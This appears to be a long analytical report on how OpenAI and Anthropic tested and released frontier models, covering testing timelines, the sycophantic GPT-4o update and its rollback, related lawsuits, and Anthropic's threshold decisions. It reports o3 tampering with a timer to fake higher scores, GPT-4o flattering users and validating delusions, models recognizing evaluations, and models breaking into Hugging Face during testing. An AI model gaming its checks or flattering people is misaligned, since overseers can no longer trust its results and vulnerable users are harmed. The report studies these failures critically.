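OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. For o3 it did train special versions, including one with its refusals removed. That is useful, but a model that will answer any question about viruses is still different from one that has had further training in virology. OpenAI's revised framework, dated the day before o3's release, lists further training as an example of what testers should do when the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The testing of o3 was lighter than OpenAI's earlier promise suggested, though there is a reasonable case for lighter testing when a model stays on OpenAI's computers, because outsiders have fewer ways to retrain it.

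### Whether OpenAI tested the model it released

The Financial Times' sources also objected that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept improving the model. A former member of the technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

The o3 system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI ran its automated tests throughout training and again on the launch candidates, the versions it intended to release. According to the card, outside assessors also received these candidates as well as early checkpoints, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Outside red-teamers looking for problems with images received several checkpoints over time, and OpenAI combined the results, so readers can't tell whether the last checkpoint was better or worse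 than the first.

OpenAI was open about testing versions of its models that were not yet final. Its *o3-mini System Card*, from earlier in 2025, lists a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions tested and warns that exact figures for the model in use may vary.

How much this matters depends on the test. Most of a model's knowledge of biology comes from the bulk of its training, so a late adjustment to its style probably won't change that knowledge much. Its refusals may change more, because companies often add or strengthen them in late training. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the o3 version without refusals scored above 20% on every stage of making a biological threat, while the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI made those versions different on purpose, so the contrast is extreme, but it shows that two versions of a model can share nearly all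 their knowledge and behave in opposite ways.

Some critics have pointed to a much larger change. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, and it scored as high as 88%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 differed from that preview. This is a good reason not to assume that two models called "o3" are the same. But the December test was a public demonstration of ability four months before the release, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's safety tests relied on the same preview.

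OpenAI could easily support its claim that the tested checkpoint and the released model were "basically identical" by publishing both models' scores on the same questions. It should already have many of these scores from the final sweep. Until someone compares them, the claim seems plausible for knowledge and ability, but weaker for refusals and other behavior.

### What automation can make up for

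OpenAI argued for automated tests in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. It reasoned that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it could release them more often. It wanted "scalable" tests that could keep up, and occasional slower studies to confirm that the quick tests still measured the right thing.

Part of this argument is correct. If a stored set of 10,000 questions takes a month to run on one computer, it takes about a day on 30, and the evidence is just as good. Some of GPT-4's six months of testing presumably went into inventing tests that later teams could reuse. There may even have been a one-hour test by 2025 for the danger that originally took two months to find. Testers could easily do more in a week in 2025 than in a week in 2023.

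Discovery is harder to speed up. Someone notices an odd answer, wonders about it, writes a new test and runs it, and often the result suggests another test. More computers don't help much while a person is thinking. Suppose that testers have the same chance each day of finding a certain danger, and that finding it takes them τ days on average. Their chance of finding it within *T* days is then

1 − e^(−*T*/τ)

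GPT-4's two months suggest 60 days as an illustrative value of τ, though one case can't establish an average.

| Testing time | Chance of finding the danger if it takes 60 days on average | Chance if automation makes discovery 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 69% |
| 15 days | 22% | 92% |
| 180 days | 95% | Over 99% |

On these assumptions, a team with a week would have to discover problems about 26 times faster to match a team with six months. Automation might make that possible for some dangers, for example if one program writes thousands of attacks and another reads the replies, but it might not help at all with others. OpenAI said that automation had shortened the tests, but not how much it had sped up the discovery of new problems, which OpenAI would need to show to justify the shorter schedule.

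METR's work on o3 shows what human review can add to automated scoring. One of its tasks asks a model to make a piece of software run faster. In five of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. A program that only read the scores would have counted these attempts as highly successful, but METR detected the cheating and scored them as zero.

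Shortening testing is also riskier when a model is close to a threshold. OpenAI rated every risk from GPT-4o except persuasion as low, so a week may well have been enough to show that the model would not help anyone build a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category either, but OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices. Such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a few more weeks of testing could have changed the group's finding.

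Neither launch seems to have led to a catastrophe, which is weak evidence in OpenAI's favor. Even a model that had crossed the threshold for biological risk would probably not cause a disaster in its first year, because few people want to make biological weapons and they need more than advice.

### The records that would settle it

Most of this dispute is about facts that OpenAI could look up. A log of each test would show when it started and ended, which checkpoint it used, and what testers had planned to run but dropped. The dates of the important findings would be even more useful. If testers found their last serious problem on day three of nine and spent the other six days confirming it, the schedule was probably long enough. If they were still finding new problems on day nine, the schedule was too short, however many tests they had completed.

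Judging the automation defense would require comparing the quick tests' scores with the results of slower studies on the same model, to see how often the quick tests missed something. For GPT-4o, the two persuasion analyses and an explanation of the alleged flaw would be enough.

OpenAI's framework calls for publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for a release, but not how long the tests took. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully. California later gained the power to fine OpenAI for violating its framework, but that power would not apply to a nine-day testing schedule, because such a schedule does not violate the framework.

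On the day of o3's release, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Under a common rule, Murati could have agreed to the extra weeks without giving Google the advantage, since Google would have had to wait too. But the rule would have to bind every company, or one that ignored it would gain the most.

### Testing periods in 2026

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Axios did not name the companies or models, so their complaints can't be counted as a third case against OpenAI. There appears to be no public list of testing periods by model that would show whether their experience was typical.

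A day of access may also allow less testing than it seems to. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Tests also need more computing power as models take on longer tasks.

The case for automation is now harder to make in one respect, because the best models score highly on many of the stored tests for hacking. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such a test would run quickly but be slow and expensive to write. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the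 Russian and North Korean governments.

Testing is also difficult because models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. Extra days do not automatically help, since a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test can keep doing so for months.

Some evaluators now think the weeks before a release are the wrong period to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. In one recent example, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month while the company was still testing them. Hobbhahn and others want outsiders to start testing while a model is in training. That would give them more time without delaying the launch, but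 more of their evidence would come from early checkpoints.

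## Testers' doubts about a ChatGPT update in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The automated tests had looked good and the users who tried the update had liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, started withdrawing it four days later, and then admitted the launch had been a mistake.

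The problem was sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could endanger people in poor mental health. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

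### How training rewarded flattery

Late in training, a model writes replies to sample questions, and the training system scores them using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

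Suppose the model writes two replies about the cereal cafe. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights, so these are invented.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This probably won't sell" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| "This has potential" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Raising the weight shifts training from favoring the honest reply to favoring the flattering one, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company suspected that together they had caused the trouble.

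### The decision to launch

The fullest account of the internal debate is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. A version called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The product team, under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat that return rate as an important measure of success.

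HH also had to undergo a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI did not count the Slack discussion as part of the testing. The difference matters because a manager can overrule a feeling that something is slightly off more easily than an objection that the model is doing something the company's own rules discourage. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already had a section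 against sycophancy, as Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A simple version is to ask a model a factual question, ask it again after mentioning that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. OpenAI could have run a similar test on HH before launch.

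OpenAI had to choose between good test results and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose the test results, mainly because users in the trial had liked the model. Neither account names the person who made the decision or mentions an appeal by the testers. The Preparedness Framework would have been little help to the testers because it does not normally cover small updates.

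### The rollback and the version that replaced it

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation on April 29. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a much more detailed one on May 2.

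The quick withdrawal counts in favor of OpenAI's policy of releasing models and fixing what goes wrong, but the replacement, GG, a version from late March, had a similar fault. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. In March, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. OpenAI went back to GG because an older version would have lacked improvements in math, science and coding. It therefore again accepted some sycophancy in return for better scores, this time knowing about the problem.

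### The new launch rules

On May 2, OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behavior before each launch. Made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or "qualitative signals", even when the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch.

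The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated tests and A/B trials. It said it would check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec and sometimes let volunteers try an update before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behavior, or what would happen if that person disagreed with the testers. A manager could still listen to the testers, decide that their doubts were minor, and launch the model. In November, Georgetown Law (2025) published proposals that would help, including requiring companies to publish their approval processes and document who authorized each release. It also proposed separating safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue.

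There is some evidence that OpenAI has improved its models' behavior since then. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

It is much harder to tell whether the rule about qualitative signals has ever stopped a release. Leaving aside GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in 2026, there appears to be no public case of the company holding back a model because testers disliked its behavior, though it may have done so without announcing it.

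The pressure to keep users coming back continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

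### How much a tester's impression should count

One reasonable objection to giving testers this much power is that colleagues can't check a feeling that a model is slightly off. If every such feeling could stop a launch, OpenAI might never update anything. Testers may also dislike any change to a voice they helped create, and Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. We remember HH because the testers were right about it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often they worried about an update that turned out fine.

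Suppose that one major update in 20 has a serious behavior problem, and that testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. The chance that an update is bad, given that they object to it, is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

On these invented figures, about five out of six objections would be false alarms, so a permanent veto would be a bad idea. But an objection would still raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 5% to 17%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, testers would object to roughly one good update a year. For a product with 500 million users, it seems reasonable to delay that update for a week while someone works out what is bothering the testers and writes a test for it.

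The favorable A/B result should not have reassured OpenAI much, either. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic update would probably do at least as well in such a trial as a good one. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy at all. Neither result did much to address the testers' doubts, so the programmer Simon Willison was right, in commenting on OpenAI's second explanation, to call letting the results overrule the vibe checks "the biggest miss" (Willison 2025).

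An earlier study should also have made OpenAI wary of using the return rate as a sign of quality. In fall 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at MIT spent a month following 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. An update can therefore bring people back more often without being good for them. The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, because lonely people may use it more.

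Testers' impressions have limits too. It is unclear what Model Behavior thought of GG in March, but if the team approved it, they missed a milder form of the same problem. People may notice a sudden change in tone more easily than a gradual one. Automated tests are better at detecting gradual changes, once someone has decided what to count. Adler later ran such tests on Allan Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, which had persuaded Brooks that he had broken modern cryptography. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

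### What the lawsuits allege about testing

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. Dozens of private suits have followed. Lawyers asking a court to coordinate the first eight in California alleged that OpenAI had distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", according to papers attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Brooks alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025).

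The most detailed allegations are in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice killed herself in July 2025, alleges that Altman cut months of GPT-4o testing to one week so that OpenAI could launch before Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida makes similar allegations, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

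These claims are about the original GPT-4o launch in 2024. They rely heavily on press reports and in places go beyond them. Fortune's sources said it was Murati who refused the extra time. Carrier's lawyers also apply the phrase "recipe for disaster" to the testing of GPT-4o, but the tester who said it to the Financial Times was talking about o3. The one-week tests were for catastrophic risks, so longer tests might not have revealed sycophancy.

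OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because the company concedes that its tests "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch sycophantic behavior. But HH was in use for only a few days, and Alice Carrier died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. Her mother would have to show that later versions had the same fault and that better tests would have prevented the harm. The report that GG was also sycophantic could help her show the first.

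Carrier and Florida also allege that OpenAI designed the sycophancy to keep users talking. The rollback suggests that HH's flattery was an accident. But OpenAI selected HH partly because people returned to it more often, so a court may not find the allegation far-fetched.

OpenAI has said it "didn't cut corners" in testing GPT-4o. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When eight more states sued on October 14, 2026, OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Those states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the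 public about safety but also allege insufficient testing, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 of the private suits. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In June a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI and asked about sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If investigators or plaintiffs obtain the messages from Model Behavior's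 Slack channel, they should be able to see whether the testers named the problem before launch and who read their warning.

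## How Anthropic decides when test results are unclear

Anthropic has increasingly been unable to tell from its tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards because of that uncertainty. In February 2026 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out a different danger, and later that month it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

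Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from Anthropic's own documents. People at OpenAI and Google have given journalists detailed accounts of arguments over releases, but no Anthropic employee appears to have done so for these releases. This may be because Anthropic's staff argue less or because they leak less.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models. ASL-3 added stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

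The policy required the people who wanted to release a model to show that it was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

For Claude Opus 4, the most informative test was a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

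Opus 4 passed narrowly, but Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each group's average, so the ratio between them is very uncertain. The ratio would be 1.3 if the true averages were 50% for the Opus 4 group and 38% for the other group, and 6.3 if they were 76% and 12%. Those are extreme cases, but both of Anthropic's limits fall well between them, so a trial this small could not reliably tell an acceptable model from an alarming one.

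The other biology tests disagreed with each other.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4's result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | Just inside the acceptable range |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules the danger out; above 0.8 points to it | 0.83 | Over the upper limit |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | Unclear |
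| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Well below the limit |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it | Little, since an older Claude model also beat the experts |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days red-teaming the model. They found substantially more risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors too.

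Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside it, raised scores in the planning trial by only 1.7 times and stayed at ASL-2. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research group Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision on Opus 4. The tests did not prove that the model was dangerous. But under its policy, Anthropic only had to decide whether it could show that the model was safe enough for ASL-2, and with results like these it could not.

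The decision was up to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They received a report on the model's abilities from the Frontier Red Team and a critique of it from a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team. Anthropic seems not to have published the critique, so outsiders can't tell whether the stress testing team wanted a different outcome.

The report to the decision-makers included scores from any checkpoint of Opus 4, not just the release candidate. This avoids part of the problem critics raised about OpenAI's o3. An older checkpoint could make Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was, but a weak score from one checkpoint could not hide a strong score from another. This practice does not help if the final model has an ability that none of the tests measured.

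Preparation probably mattered as much as the burden of proof. After launching the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't shown they were necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start finding faults in them. When the ambiguous results arrived, Anthropic could therefore be cautious without holding back its best model. If the safeguards had still been six months from completion, many people would have had a reason to argue that they were unnecessary because 2.53 is less than 2.8.

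The safeguards also imposed a fairly small burden. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. Because the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, the company set up exemptions for vetted customers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

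Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections described in *Activating ASL3 Protections* if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. The decision to activate them dealt with weapons and theft, not the deceptive behavior that led Apollo Research to advise against releasing an early version of the model.

### A staff survey in place of a test

The 2025 policy had another threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had tested for this with tasks such as speeding up code and training small models. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of these tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too well for them to show the limit of its ability. *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the tests "no longer provide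 useful evidence for ruling out" the danger.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It had included similar surveys in its system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but as one item among many. The best account of the 2026 survey is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic gave METR the list of questions, along with summaries of what happened afterward.

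The crucial question for the sixteen employees who answered was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven chose the most skeptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not.

Anthropic then contacted the five by direct message. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. That was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct its risk report.

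Asking people what they meant is reasonable, especially when the question is complicated, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Suppose three of the 16 misunderstood the question in a way that made the model seem more capable, and three others in a way that made it seem less capable. Following up with only the first three corrects their errors but not the other three's, so the survey becomes more reassuring even if everyone is honest. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with all 16.

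METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries. It was more concerned about the answer options. An employee who thought there was a 49% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have ticked the same box as one who thought the chance was 1%, so a unanimous result would be compatible with a very serious risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

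The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened by telling employees it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought 16 responses were too few, and said its earlier research on software developers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work. The employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that range must reflect different jobs, but such wide disagreement about the model's current effect gives reason to doubt the group's predictions for the next three months.

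The argument that the survey was supposed to support also had a gap. METR pointed out that a model could run all the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the research direction. That would not fully automate AI research, but it might speed it up enough to cause the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. Neither the public use nor METR's official review, which began on March 6, could have informed the release decision, because both came after it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR reports that the company made no redactions.

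In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responded "Yikes" to the use of a survey, but added that every other company's system was worse. In thezvi's view, releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct, but Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer about a stronger model.

It is unclear why Anthropic didn't treat Opus 4.6 as it had treated Opus 4. Under the 2025 policy, crossing the research threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own harmful goals. On February 10, Anthropic published a report on much the same subject, the risk of sabotage. In a statement that day, it said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If Anthropic had acted as though the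 model had crossed, the only real added burden would have been showing that Opus 4.6 was far from the next research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Its tests were not much help with that either.

Two weeks later, a new version of the policy made the question that the employees had answered obsolete. Instead of an entry-level researcher, the threshold was now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress. The difference matters because the median productivity gain in the survey was 100%, which is a doubling, so under the productivity reading the typical employee had already reported something close to the threshold.

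### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. It called the program Project Glasswing and gave the organizations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of the model's system card, explains that Mythos Preview was the first model the company assessed under the new policy, which puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk.

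The policy does not seem to have required this restriction. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none is specifically about hacking. The 2025 version listed hacking only as an ability to keep investigating, and mentioned limited or phased access as something to consider. Anthropic's leaders made one of their most cautious release decisions where their written rules were weakest. This reflects well on the company's judgment, but if its leaders had opposed the restriction, an employee who wanted it would have had little in the policy to cite.

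The evidence for the restriction was mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. An attacker needs both abilities, except when exploiting known flaws, many of which remain unrepaired. As with Opus 4, Anthropic acted on the more worrying interpretation.

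On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The 2025 policy had suggested a similar measure, switching to a less capable model in a particular field when full safeguards were not ready. Unlike a refusal, this still gives a user with a harmless question an answer, though a worse one. But it works only if the system recognizes which requests are dangerous.

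The general release came about two months after the restricted one. There appears to be no public account of who proposed it or whether anyone inside the company thought it was too early. It would be useful to know whether the new safeguards changed the minds of people who had supported the April restriction.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company may now have to withdraw a model even if it has found its own safeguards adequate.

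### The end of the commitment to pause

In the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the system of safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 version was more specific. If a model in training matched the capabilities of a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If Anthropic could not show that its safeguards were good enough, it would restrict the model's release and further development. In an extreme case, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights.

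Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, the company still promises delays, but only in certain situations involving a highly capable model, meaning one that reaches the new research threshold.

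| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
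| A close competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards | No promise of a delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list but follows from the other rows. People who worry about an AI race consider this situation the most likely. The first two rows require Anthropic to have clear or strong evidence about its rivals, but companies tend to keep such information secret. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

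Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

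This ambiguity was less of a problem when the precautions were feasible. When Anthropic couldn't rule out danger from Opus 4, it switched on safeguards that were nearly ready. At the next level, the same doubt might require it to defend the model's weights against the most capable governments. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A rule that requires such security whenever danger can't be ruled out would then stop the company altogether, perhaps over a model that was not dangerous.

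Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development while the careful ones lost their ability to do safety research. It had hoped governments would have acted by this stage, but they had moved slowly. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Rejecting that option is to its credit, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted far less criticism.

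The argument against pausing alone is serious, but it depends on how far ahead the careless companies are and how much the careful one achieves by staying in the race. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it gave up the commitment before ever having to pause under it. A critic can reasonably reply that a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps its promise when pausing would set the company back.

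Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers disputed how clear this had been. One discussed an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that promise had an unstated condition that others delay too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

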